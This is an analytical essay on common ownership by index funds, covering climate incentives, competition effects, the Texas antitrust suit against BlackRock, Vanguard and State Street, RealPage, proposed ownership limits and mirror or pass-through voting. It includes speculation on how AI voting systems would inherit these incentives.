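Tallarita uses the term "portfolio primacy" for maximizing the whole portfolio's value even at the expense of some companies in it. Tallarita expects this strategy to do little for the climate even if managers adopt it, partly because they can't influence most oil producers. Among 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad world index, those with an insider who owns more than 20% make up 61% of the total market value. Outside the US, Canada and the UK, the share is 94%. These insiders are often governments or founding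 families with little reason to give up profit for the sake of other companies. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021), in *Controlling Externalities*, likewise found that index funds direct their environmental efforts mostly at companies in countries where companies usually have no dominant shareholder.

Much climate damage also falls on people and businesses that index funds do not own. Small farmers grow about 90% of Nigeria's rice, wheat and cotton, and no stock index includes them. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but provide only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. A fund may even prefer measures that protect only its own companies, such as moving their offices away from the coast, which leaves their former neighbors exposed to flooding.

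Gordon answers that preventing an economy-wide disaster protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders. This argument is persuasive for a banking crisis, which hurts almost everyone at once, but less so for damage concentrated in places where large companies earn little.

When climate damage occurs matters to an investor as much as where it occurs. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the economy and a measure taken in 2023 that prevents $1 trillion of damage in 2100. The fund's share of the benefit is $10 billion, but its value in 2023 is $10 billion ÷ (1 + r)⁷⁷, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 2%, a rate most experts find acceptable for climate policy, the fund should be willing to pay up to $2.2 billion for the measure. At 7%, roughly the long-run return on stocks, it should pay no more than $55 million.

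Tallarita concedes that markets might discount climate benefits at a lower rate than ordinary profits. One reason is that preventing damage works like insurance, with the largest benefits when the economy is doing badly. Gordon adds that the damage may come sooner and more abruptly than smooth projections imply, for instance if an ice sheet slides into the sea. Both points would raise the $55 million figure, but neither comes with an estimate of how much.

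### Funds that would lose money

US law requires a manager to run each fund for that fund's own investors. To see how often their interests would conflict, Tallarita took the 20 Big Three index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon and simulated an emissions cut that takes $1 trillion off oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to all others. Every oil company loses about 16.8% of its value, and every other company gains about 1.1%. Two of State Street's funds show the conflict:

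| State Street fund | Oil holdings | Other holdings | Loss on oil | Gain on others | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | $11.3 billion | $399.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion | +$2.6 billion |
| Energy fund | $25.3 billion | None | $4.2 billion | None | −$4.2 billion |

In the simulation, BlackRock's and Vanguard's funds gain overall, while State Street's lose. But if small companies gain proportionally more than large ones, which is plausible because small companies find it harder to adapt, most of the 20 funds lose.

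Condon sees an advantage in managers' habit of voting all their funds' shares together, because a central office can pursue the whole fund family's interests at little legal risk. By 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission had punished only one manager for conflicted voting. Tallarita replies that investors in the energy fund would notice and leave, and might sue.

Kahan and Rock argue that corporate law expects directors to serve their own company, not their shareholders' other investments. Gordon counters that courts already let directors favor one group of owners. In a 1971 case, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld dividends that the oil company Sinclair had made a subsidiary pay, even though they left the subsidiary short of cash for exploration and Sinclair used its part of the money to explore elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the subsidiary's other shareholders received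 the same dividend per share as Sinclair, whereas a person who owns only Exxon stock would get nothing from the insurers and hotels that benefit from an emissions cut. Gordon thinks the real test is whether shareholders vote the directors out.

The columnist Matt Levine made a more practical objection to Tallarita, which is that regulation may well be better, but BlackRock will probably do something even if politicians won't. Tallarita worries that relying on BlackRock could make regulation even less likely. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, conservatives and moderates who read about private climate efforts became more supportive of cutting carbon in general, but less concerned about climate change and less supportive of some regulations.

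### A rival's lost sales are also an external cost

The incentive that leads common owners to reduce pollution also leads them to weaken competition. Suppose funds own 7% of company A and 7% of company B. In one case, A saves $5 million by dumping waste that costs B $8 million and nearby residents $4 million. In the other, A earns an extra $5 million by cutting its prices, which reduces B's profit by $8 million and benefits customers by $10 million. The funds' holdings lose $210,000 in both cases (7% of the companies' combined $3 million loss), so the funds have the same financial reason to oppose the price cut as the dumping.

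| | A | B | People outside the portfolio | Funds with 7% of both | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dumps waste | +$5 million | −$8 million | −$4 million | −$210,000 | −$7 million |
| A cuts prices | +$5 million | −$8 million | +$10 million | −$210,000 | +$7 million |

The funds lose as much from the dumping as from the price cut, so they have equal reason to oppose both, even though stopping the dumping helps the public and stopping the price cut hurts it.

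Gordon argues that reducing systematic risk doesn't raise the competition problem, because consumers benefit as well. That holds for an owner who cares only about economy-wide disasters, but an owner who maximizes portfolio value has no reason to stop at preventing them. The same decision can also reduce both systematic risk and competition. If an oil company pumps less, emissions may fall, but the price of oil rises and the owner's other oil companies earn more.

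A universal owner would still object to some price increases. Higher oil prices raise costs for airlines and chemical makers in the same portfolio. The owner loses least when the buyers are households, as with breakfast cereal.

### What a portfolio-wide AI system would count

An AI allocator would inherit these incentives if it aimed at the combined value of the portfolios it managed, could estimate how companies affect one another, and influenced enough votes for companies to listen. Under those assumptions, what it did about a harm would depend mainly on who bears it:

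| Harm | Who bears most of it | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| A bank takes risks that could start a crisis | Other holdings and the public | Reduce it |
| A factory pollutes water that listed food companies use | Other holdings | Reduce it |
| A company emits carbon | Some holdings, but also poor countries and future generations | Reduce it somewhat |
| A lawful chemical plant makes its neighbors ill | People near the plant | Mostly ignore it |
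| Rivals charge households more | Consumers | Increase it |
| Employers compete less for staff | Workers | Increase it |

The last row follows the same logic as the price cut. A company that offers higher pay to attract a rival's staff imposes a cost on the rival, so an owner of both would prefer that it not make the offer. The chemical plant would get attention only if lawsuits or a damaged reputation threatened its owner's profits.

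Better analysis alone would not make the system do much more about carbon. In Tallarita's example, lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the amount the fund should pay by about 40, so whoever chose that rate would largely decide the system's climate policy. AI could also make it easy to vote each fund's shares separately, which would fit the law as Tallarita reads it. But if State Street's energy fund and S&P 500 fund each voted in its own interest, about 69% of their combined oil holdings would be voted against the emissions cut, because the energy fund holds more than twice as much oil stock.

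Investors are consumers too, so a provider might tell the system to count its clients' household bills as well as their portfolios, but this would have a limited effect because stock ownership is so unequal. Suppose higher grocery prices cost ten households $100 a year each and raise companies' profits by $800. If one household owns all the shares, it gains $700 after paying its own higher grocery bill, and the other nine lose $100 each. A system serving only the shareholding household would still favor the price increase.

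## Texas against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street

An owner of several coal producers might want all of them to mine less, either to slow climate change or to raise the price of coal. Texas and ten other states accused BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of causing such a cut, and sued them in a federal court in eastern Texas on November 27, 2024. Two more states joined later. In the complaint, available from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), the states argued that coal producers had spent four years following the commands of BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, and other fund managers instead of responding to market prices.

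Hemphill and Kahan had doubted that fund managers often make targeted demands on companies, partly because they expected evidence of such demands to leak. In the coal case, much of the alleged evidence was the managers' own public climate commitments.

### What the states alleged

The three managers held shares in competing coal companies. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states alleged that the managers used those shares, and the votes attached to them, to press the companies to cut output. All three had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses large emitters to reduce emissions. The states treated these memberships as evidence that the managers had agreed to act together. They asked for damages, fines and an order that could force the managers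 to sell coal shares. They also accused BlackRock of misleading investors by using its ordinary funds to pursue climate goals.

S&P Global (2025) reports figures from the complaint showing that profits at Peabody, a large coal producer, rose by 853.9%, or $1.59 billion, while its output fell by 25.5%. Companies that agreed to restrict supply would show this pattern, but so would companies that could not expand in time to exploit a brief jump in prices. S&P Global notes that transport problems caused much of the jump, that new mines take a long time to open, and that utilities can burn stockpiled coal while they wait for prices to fall.

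BlackRock answered that output had declined because power plants had been buying less coal for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. Weaker demand explains the long decline better than the years of high profits, since it should push prices down. The supply problems that S&P Global describes explain the profits better.

### The Clayton Act and the Sherman Act

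The states relied mainly on two federal statutes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring any part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove an agreement or show that prices have risen. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied section 7 to the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and had bought the stock about 30 years before the government sued. A minority stake can therefore violate section 7 even if nobody objected when the investor bought it.

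Section 7 exempts an investor who buys stock "solely for investment" and does not use it, "by voting or otherwise," to lessen competition or attempt to do so. An index fund easily meets the first condition because it buys the stocks on a published list. Whether it keeps the exemption depends on how its manager uses the votes and any other influence the shares bring.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement requires at least two independent parties, and a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one. Rivals do not break this law by separately making the same decision. Courts therefore look for "plus factors," facts that make an agreement more likely than coincidence, such as conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

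In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the states. The agencies argued that the investment exemption does not protect managers who use shares in rival companies to reduce output. MLex reports that David Lawrence, a Justice Department lawyer, told the court that consumers needed protection from harmful asset management strategies.

At a hearing that June, Judge Jeremy Kernodle questioned whether pressing companies for more detailed climate disclosures was enough to support the case, but on August 1 he let the federal claims go ahead. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the decision does not establish that the managers reduced coal output.

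On section 7, Kernodle pointed to dozens of examples of pressure, including votes against coal company directors over inadequate disclosure of climate risks. He rejected the managers' argument that the statute doesn't cover partial stock purchases by institutional investors, and found that the managers did not qualify for the investment exemption at this stage. On section 1, he relied on the fact that the managers joined a climate initiative around the same time, and on plus factors such as their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change."

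The section 7 reasoning is stronger than the reasoning about an agreement. People who share a moral conviction often act alike without arranging it, so sharing one is weak evidence of an agreement. Joining an alliance with public commitments is better evidence, but the states would still have to show that the managers agreed to reduce coal output, not just to disclose risks or support climate goals in general.

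### Vanguard's settlement and a new attorney general

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million, less than 2% of the rise in Peabody's profits. For five years it must vote and talk to companies solely in the financial interest of each US fund's investors. It may not urge any company to reduce carbon emissions, or pressure a company by threatening to sell its shares. It also promised to give investors a choice of how to vote in funds that together hold at least half of its US stock fund assets, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office.

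NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) adds that Vanguard can no longer oppose directors in order to change a company's environmental or social conduct. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought these terms matched existing industry practice. BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals had fallen from over 40% in 2021 to under 2% in 2025, although it still opposed 124 directors that year because their companies lagged on climate reporting.

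The settlement does little to reduce the incentive to soften competition. An S&P 500 fund holds shares in several airlines, so a manager who served only that fund's investors could still prefer that the airlines not undercut one another. The duty to serve each fund separately would matter more for managers like Fidelity, whose funds hold shares in very different sets of airlines.

BlackRock and State Street did not settle. In March 2026 they asked the judge to throw out claims based on what people paid for electricity. Federal antitrust law generally lets only direct buyers recover damages, and the managers argued that the path from their investments to electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties." The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in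 US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). A win for the managers would reduce the money at stake without ending the case. Neither Law360's chronology nor the Climate Litigation Database lists a ruling on the request.

A change of attorney general may affect the case before it reaches trial. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, will replace Ken Paxton, the Republican who led the suit, in January 2027. Since the November election, Paxton's office has dropped close to two dozen contentious lawsuits, mostly against nonprofits and individuals. Johnson called those suits "bogus" in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026). He also plans to review all the others, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026).

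Johnson does not appear to have said publicly what Texas will do about the coal case, and the available evidence is mixed. Johnson names antitrust enforcement among the office's most urgent priorities. But in *The Price Texas Paid for Injecting Politics Into Free-Market Capitalism* (2026), Johnson attacked a 2021 Texas law that punished financial firms for supposedly boycotting oil and gas, and said the threat behind it did not exist. Johnson also noted in the article that existing laws already allow the state to punish firms that promote anticompetitive practices.

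Republican leaders in Texas have meanwhile become friendlier to BlackRock. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes a May event at which Fink joined the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Even if Texas withdrew, the other states could continue the case.

### If an AI system decided the votes

No court is known to have applied either statute to votes that an AI system decided, so what follows is inference. Suppose BlackRock told an AI system to maximize the combined value of everything its funds own, and the system then voted against coal company directors who planned to open a mine.

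BlackRock would be the defendant under section 7, because its funds acquired the shares. The states would not need to prove that anyone at BlackRock understood the system's reasons. The investment exemption excludes investors who use their stock to reduce competition or to try to reduce it, so BlackRock probably could not claim the exemption just because no human intended that result. BlackRock's instruction to the system would also be evidence that BlackRock was not a passive investor.

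The states would still have to connect the votes to lower output. In the coal case they could quote public pledges, but an AI system might cast the same votes without any pledge or public explanation. The states would then need its instructions and logs, or a test of how it votes when the other coal companies are removed from the portfolio.

Selective omission would be harder to challenge. If the AI system advised a coal company on cutting costs but never mentioned a profitable new mine, a court might not consider that silence a use of the stock. The exemption could then protect selective omission, the mechanism that Hemphill and Kahan consider most plausible.

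Section 1 would not apply if BlackRock acted alone through its own system, no matter how many of its funds' votes the system decided. If Vanguard separately bought the same model and voted the same way, that would be parallel conduct. Each manager's contract with the model provider would be an agreement, but buying software doesn't normally restrain trade. The states would need something that connected the managers to one another.

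### RealPage and rivals that share a supplier

In what antitrust lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, rivals coordinate through a common supplier or customer. That company is the hub, and the rivals' separate dealings with it are the spokes. Courts usually also require a rim, which is an agreement among the rivals themselves, although plaintiffs can prove it indirectly.

The classic case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), also came from Texas. In 1934 the manager of two movie theater chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make competing theaters charge at least 25 cents for later showings of major films. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the rest. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could infer an agreement from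 these facts, even without evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another.

The closest modern precedent for many managers relying on one AI model is the litigation over RealPage, a company whose software recommends apartment rents. Landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and occupancy, which the software used in its recommendations to competing landlords. Tenants sued, and in December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main case proceed. The judge thought it plausible that landlords had shared their data because they expected their rivals to do the same. But the judge declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal price fixing, so the tenants would have to show that it harmed competition on balance.

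The Justice Department and several states brought their own case against RealPage in August 2024 and later added large landlords as defendants. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Under the settlement, its software may not use rivals' current private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that kept rents from falling or aligned them among competitors, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A month earlier, Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, and 25 other companies had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle the tenants' case. Because these cases settled, they did not establish how much coordination through shared software is legal.

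A federal appeals court ruling from August 2025 may show where liability stops. The court rejected a case that guests had brought against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The guests no longer argued that the hotels had agreed among themselves, and the software did not pool the hotels' confidential data. The court held that rivals do not restrain trade merely by each buying the same pricing service.

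A voting model used by several fund managers would differ from RealPage in ways that affect both sides:

| | Landlords using RealPage | Fund managers using one voting model |
|---|---|---|
| What the users compete for | Tenants | Savers' money |
| Who would pay more | The users' own customers | Customers of the companies they own |
| Private data the users might share | Rents and occupancy | Planned votes and private talks with companies |
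| Cost of acting alone | Empty apartments | Little more than a lost vote |

The coal ruling helps plaintiffs with the second row, because Kernodle accepted, at least at an early stage, that an agreement among fund managers could illegally restrain competition among the companies they own. But the last row helps the managers. A landlord who charges more than every nearby competitor loses tenants, so a court can infer that the landlord expected others to raise rents too. A fund manager who votes against a new mine and is outvoted loses almost nothing, so the vote is weaker evidence of an agreement.

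Plaintiffs would have a better case if the provider told each manager which others had signed up, gave the model all their planned votes before a meeting, or designed it to serve their joint interest. If every manager used a model that relied only on public information and voted for each client separately, the votes might still match without breaking section 1. Terms like RealPage's would not prevent matching votes, because they restrict rivals' private data and features that align rents but let companies use the same software.

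### A limit on owning rivals

Proving an agreement, or an effect on output, takes years of litigation. Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a simpler rule in *A Proposal to Limit the Anticompetitive Power of Institutional Investors* (2017). In each concentrated industry, an investor could hold either no more than 1% of the industry or shares in only one company. Regulators would publish a list of these industries each year. Stand-alone index funds would be exempt if they never talked to companies about their business and always cast their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

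Suppose four airlines are worth $20 billion each, and a manager's funds own 7% of each, or $5.6 billion in total. The manager could cut this to $800 million spread across the industry, or put all $5.6 billion into one airline and own 28% of it. If three managers in this position each chose a different airline, no two airlines would share a large owner. If all the other shareholders were tiny, as in the earlier example, profit weights among those three airlines would fall from about 1 to 0.

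Savers would then be more exposed to trouble at a single airline. Posner and colleagues argue that savers would lose little, because most of the benefit of diversification comes from investing in many industries. That is a reasonable answer for a saver whose fund owns one company in each of 50 industries. But the proposal would still prevent the largest managers from offering an ordinary S&P 500 fund unless that fund were passive and stand-alone.

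Deciding what counts as an industry would also be difficult. PepsiCo sells cereal through Quaker and competes with Coca-Cola in soft drinks. A manager that chose General Mills as its only cereal company would have to sell PepsiCo, even if it owned no other soft-drink maker. The airline evidence is consistent with an effect of zero to a few percent, which is weak support for reorganizing funds so extensively.

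The law professor Edward Rock and the economist Daniel Rubinfeld worried that strict limits would discourage investors from improving how companies are run. They proposed protecting investors from antitrust liability for stakes of up to 15%, as long as the investors had no board seat and engaged only in normal corporate governance. This would give investors more certainty, but most of the Big Three's stakes would qualify, and the incentive to weaken competition would remain.

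None of these limits would apply to a model provider, because it owns no shares. Suppose 30 managers each hold 0.9% of every company in an industry and all let one AI system decide their votes. Each manager is under the 1% limit, but the system decides 27% of the votes at every company. Breaking up large managers could encourage this arrangement, since a small firm has more reason to buy a voting system than to build one.

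The exemption for passive index funds would prevent the system from deciding those funds' votes, but it could increase the weight of the votes the system did decide. If passive funds hold 21% of a company and split their votes in the same proportions as the other 79%, a system that decides 20% of all the votes in effect decides about 25% (20 ÷ 79), assuming everyone else votes.

A limit could cover the provider if it counted the votes a company controls as well as the shares it owns. It could use the definition of a "beneficial owner" in US securities law, which for disclosure purposes includes anyone with the power to direct how someone else's shares are voted. A system with full discretion over votes might give its provider that power. A provider that only sends recommendations could argue that its clients make the decisions, even if they accept nearly all of its advice. A workable rule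 would therefore have to consider how often clients depart from that advice.

Texas may consider part of this problem. Before the election, Johnson proposed reviewing how the state's consumer protection, fair competition and employment laws should change to address harm from AI (Axios, *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan*, 2026).

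## Index fund votes

The coal case was about how three managers used the votes attached to their funds' shares. The fund is the legal shareholder, but a small stewardship team at the firm that manages it decides how to vote. Griffith points out in *Opt-In Stewardship* that activist hedge funds rely on winning mutual funds' support for their campaigns.

### A fifth of the shares and a quarter of the votes

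Many shareholders never vote, so fund managers who always vote have more influence than their holdings suggest. Individual investors voted only 29% of their shares in 2017. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst calculated that the Big Three held an average of 20.5% of each S&P 500 company that year but cast 25.4% of the votes, with Vanguard casting 11.1%, BlackRock 8.7% and State Street 5.6%.

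The percentage of S&P 500 shares held outside the Big Three had been shrinking by 0.84% a year. Bebchuk and Hirst projected that if this continued, the three managers would hold 27.6% of the shares by 2028 and 33.4% by 2038. Their share of the votes would be higher, at 34% after one decade and about 41% after two, according to Optimizer Online.

More recent figures are less precise. BlackRock and Vanguard alone cast more than 20% of votes in 2021, according to *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), compared with 19.8% in 2017. According to *Mirror Voting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), three law professors' summary of their own research, index funds together cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest companies. This may not be a new measurement, since the professors' full paper cites Bebchuk and Hirst for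 a similar number.

Estimates of the Big Three's holdings now range from about 20% to 25% of the US market. The 2017 figures imply that other shareholders voted about 76% of their shares. If they still do, the Big Three cast roughly 25% to 31% of the votes. The top of that range is close to the projected path, while the bottom would mean their share of votes has barely grown since 2017.

The three managers' quarter of the votes is well short of a majority, but it affects how much support a proposal needs from other shareholders. A proposal needs only a third of the remaining votes to pass if all three managers vote for it, and two-thirds if they all vote against it.

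### Too much power or too little effort

In 2018 the law professor John Coates predicted that control of most public companies would soon be "in the hands of a dozen or fewer people" (quoted in Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, *Mirror Voting*, 2026). He called this the "problem of twelve." He objected mainly that these people answer to nobody. In his view, they work largely out of sight, and the millions of people their decisions affect barely know they exist. John Bogle, who founded Vanguard, gave a similar warning, according to the Mercatus Center's *Reforming Index Fund Voting*.

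A dozen people control a company only if they vote the same way, and the Big Three often don't. *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that State Street opposed 10.7% of the directors it voted on in 2025, while Vanguard opposed fewer than 5%. Each of the three is also splitting its voting team into two groups with their own decision-makers and policies, according to *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*. This would at most double the number of people who decide how the shares are voted.

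Bebchuk and Hirst have the opposite worry, that index managers spend too little on stewardship and defer to executives. BlackRock's stewardship team, the largest in the industry, has about 70 people. As Hu and colleagues report, Bebchuk and Hirst found in 2019 that BlackRock devoted fewer than four working days and $5,000 a year to a company for every billion dollars invested in it. Vanguard and State Street spent about half as much. For all three, stewardship cost less than 0.2% of their fee income.

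These averages cover both large and small companies, which may get very different amounts of time. BlackRock's funds might own 7% of a company worth $50 billion, a stake of $3.5 billion. If BlackRock spread its effort in proportion to its investments, that company would get almost 14 working days a year, enough for someone to read its filings and meet its directors. With the same 7% stake, a company worth $1 billion would get about two hours.

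In 2025 Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It talked to 1,336 of those companies, or about 10%. A team of 70 would have to settle about 11 proposals per person every working day. Many proposals are routine, such as approving an auditor, so a general policy can handle most of them.

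The voting records fit Bebchuk and Hirst's account. Semafor reports that Vanguard backed 8.6% of dissident shareholders' board candidates at Russell 3000 companies, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. In 2025 the ten largest US managers, which include the Big Three, supported management more often than the next 40, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026).

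Frequent support doesn't prove deference, however. Management's proposals averaged 95.6% support among all shareholders that year, so a fund manager who studied every ballot would probably approve most of them too. Dissidents can also propose weak candidates. Activists won several prominent contests in the 2010s and early 2020s with the Big Three's help.

The best reply to Bebchuk and Hirst is that the same questions appear on hundreds of ballots, so a manager whose fees give it little reason to study one company can work out an answer once and use it for all of them. Suppose a manager's index funds hold $2 trillion of stock and charge 0.04% a year. A voting policy that raised the value of all those companies by 0.1% would earn investors $2 billion and the manager an extra $800,000 a year, enough to pay two analysts. The individual investors who could vote instead may also make worse decisions.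 Someone with $10,000 in a company gains $100 if its value rises by 1%, which is hardly enough to justify spending an evening reading its proxy materials.

This reply works better for general rules, such as how often directors should face election, than for choosing between two candidates or judging a merger. It also doesn't solve the free-rider problem that Bebchuk and Hirst emphasize. If BlackRock pays for better stewardship, Vanguard's funds gain too because they hold the same companies, but Vanguard pays nothing. The evidence therefore suggests that index funds vote competently but spend little on it, and look closely at a small number of large or disputed cases.

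Index fund managers' limited effort is partly reassuring for competition, and may help explain why companies seem to act on less than a third of their profit weights. Coates worries that managers would still hold the votes if they, or AI systems working for them, began to vote more deliberately.

### Letting savers choose

Pass-through voting returns part of this power to savers by letting them choose how the manager votes their share of a fund. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. Vanguard's Investor Choice is the largest program for individual investors. Savers pick one policy from a menu instead of voting on each proposal, and Vanguard applies that policy to their share of each participating fund.

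Vanguard reported in September 2026 that the program had about 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*), up from 82,000 participants with about $9 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, the assets eligible for the program grew from $264 billion (Vanguard, 2025) to approximately $4 trillion (Vanguard, 2026), so participants' share of the eligible money rose only from about 3.4% to about 3.8%. Nearly all of the growth therefore came from wider eligibility, not from a greater tendency to take part.

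Vanguard also published the policies that participants chose, as a percentage of their assets:

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones, focused on wealth | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis, focused on environmental, social and governance issues | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
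| Mirror other shareholders | Not offered | Not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Do not vote | 2% | 2% | Not offered | Not offered |

Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones are proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote. The shift away from Glass Lewis's policy may reflect new participants as well as changing opinions, because the program grew from a small trial to half a million people.

Some of these choices disperse little power. Participants who picked the fund's own policy left the decision with Vanguard. The rest redirected the votes attached to about $109 billion, or 2.7% of the eligible money. At a company where the eligible funds own 8% of the shares, that is about 0.2% of all shares. More than half of the $109 billion was assigned to follow the board's recommendations, which gives executives more support rather than more scrutiny. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Brav and others,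 which found that if all index money had followed participants' choices in 2024, two shareholder proposals that passed against management's wishes would have failed.

Large clients use these programs more than individuals do. At BlackRock, institutions holding roughly a quarter of the eligible assets had enrolled, compared with under 5% of the individual accounts it invited. Vanguard will expand its program to all its US stock index funds in 2027, and investors have already chosen voting policies for another $120 billion. If participation stays near 4%, Vanguard will still decide nearly all of its votes.

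### Permission not to vote

Managers can also give up power by not voting. At the start of December 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made this easier for index funds and other passive strategies. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (Release IA-7041) confirmed that a manager does not have to accept the authority to vote a client's shares. The SEC had already taken this position in 2019, but its chairman, Paul Atkins, said voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule."

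Under the guidance, a manager and a client with a passive strategy can agree that the manager will:

- never vote;
- only vote "abstain";
- vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections, or only for a set period;
- use mirror voting, which means splitting the client's shares for and against in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes;
- pass the decision through to the fund's investors.

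The manager must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must give informed consent. When the client is a fund, its board sets the limits of the manager's authority, so the fund could stop voting without asking its millions of investors. The parties also need to put the arrangement in writing, because the SEC assumes that a contract giving a manager broad discretion covers voting.

Atkins suggested that managers consider whether researching votes makes sense for a cheap fund that only copies an index, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager who stops voting saves money but also stops opposing bad directors. The guidance permits managers not to vote but doesn't require it. The INDEX Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest fund families to follow investors' instructions and to cast the rest of their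 votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

If index funds did not take part in shareholder meetings at all, some companies could not hold valid ones, because a meeting needs a quorum, usually a majority of the shares. The SEC cites an estimate, from a September version of Hu and colleagues' paper, that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum. In June, they had estimated about 10% using each company's own quorum rules, and 3.8% if every company needed only a third of its shares. Voting "abstain" avoids the problem because the shares count as present.

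### When a holder of 25% stands aside

Not voting and mirror voting can change the outcome of a vote, even though both sound neutral. Suppose a company has 100 shares and an index manager holds 25. Holders of the other 75 shares cast 36 votes for a proposal and 24 against, and leave 15 shares unvoted. Some proposals need a majority of the votes cast, while mergers need a majority of all the shares.

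| What the index manager does | For | Against | If the proposal needs a majority of votes cast | If it needs a majority of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes against | 36 | 49 | Fails | Fails |
| Does not vote | 36 | 24 | Passes | Fails |
| Mirrors the others | 51 | 34 | Passes | Passes |
| Votes for | 61 | 24 | Passes | Passes |

Suppose an index manager holds 25 of a company's 100 shares and mirrors the other shareholders, splitting its votes in the same proportion as theirs. A merger can then pass with the support of only 36 of the other 75 shares. If the manager's shares did not exist, the merger would need 38 votes and would fail. Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, object to this kind of mirror voting for that reason. In their most extreme example, an index fund owns half of a company's 100 shares, and only one of the other 50 shares votes. The fund copies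 that vote with all its shares, which creates a quorum and passes the proposal. They would have funds adjust their votes to the voting rule for each proposal, and sometimes withhold their shares from the meeting.

Both arrangements also give more power to the shareholders who still vote. When the index manager makes its own decision, 85 shares vote, and an activist with 10 of them casts 11.8%. When the manager doesn't vote, the activist casts 10 of 60, or 16.7%. Mirror voting has the same effect, because the manager splits its 25 votes in the same proportions as the other 60. Under either arrangement, a founder with 31 shares goes from controlling 36% of the votes to 52%, enough to win any proposal that needs a majority of votes cast.

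This shift could weaken the effect of common ownership. In the earlier example, three funds each hold 7% of two rivals, each rival has its own founder with a 10% stake, and the profit weight is 0.60. If the funds voted in the same proportions as the other shareholders, each company's founder would be the only large holder whose wishes counted there. The founder owns nothing in the rival, so the weight would fall to about zero, provided the funds' managers also stopped pressing the company in private.

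In a June paper, Hu and colleagues tried to measure how often mirror voting would have mattered at real companies by recalculating 644,954 votes from 2005 through 2025. They found that mirror voting by index funds would have changed only 12 results, compared with 1,996 if the funds had abstained. The figure of 12 is much less informative than it looks, because they assumed that index funds split their shares just as all shareholders did, rather than using the funds' actual votes. Replacing those assumed votes with a copy of everyone else's could hardly change anything.

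In a later abstract of the paper, Hu and colleagues describe a refined method and report that mirror voting would have changed fewer than half a percent of outcomes. In a sample as large as the June one, that could be up to about 3,200 outcomes. One would expect few changes because directors routinely win by wide margins, but activists and executives fight over the close contests.

Recounting old votes also leaves out how people would behave under new rules. An activist who knows that each vote won adds some of the index funds' votes has more reason to start a campaign, and a founder has more reason to keep a large stake. *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) studies how mirror voting could change this kind of strategic behavior.

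### Many savers and one model

Atkins, referring to proxy advisers, also urged managers to depend less on any single source of voting advice. Savers could create a similar dependence if they received the votes and then asked the same AI model how to cast them. There appear to be no published figures on how many savers ask AI about voting policies, so the size of this effect can only be inferred.

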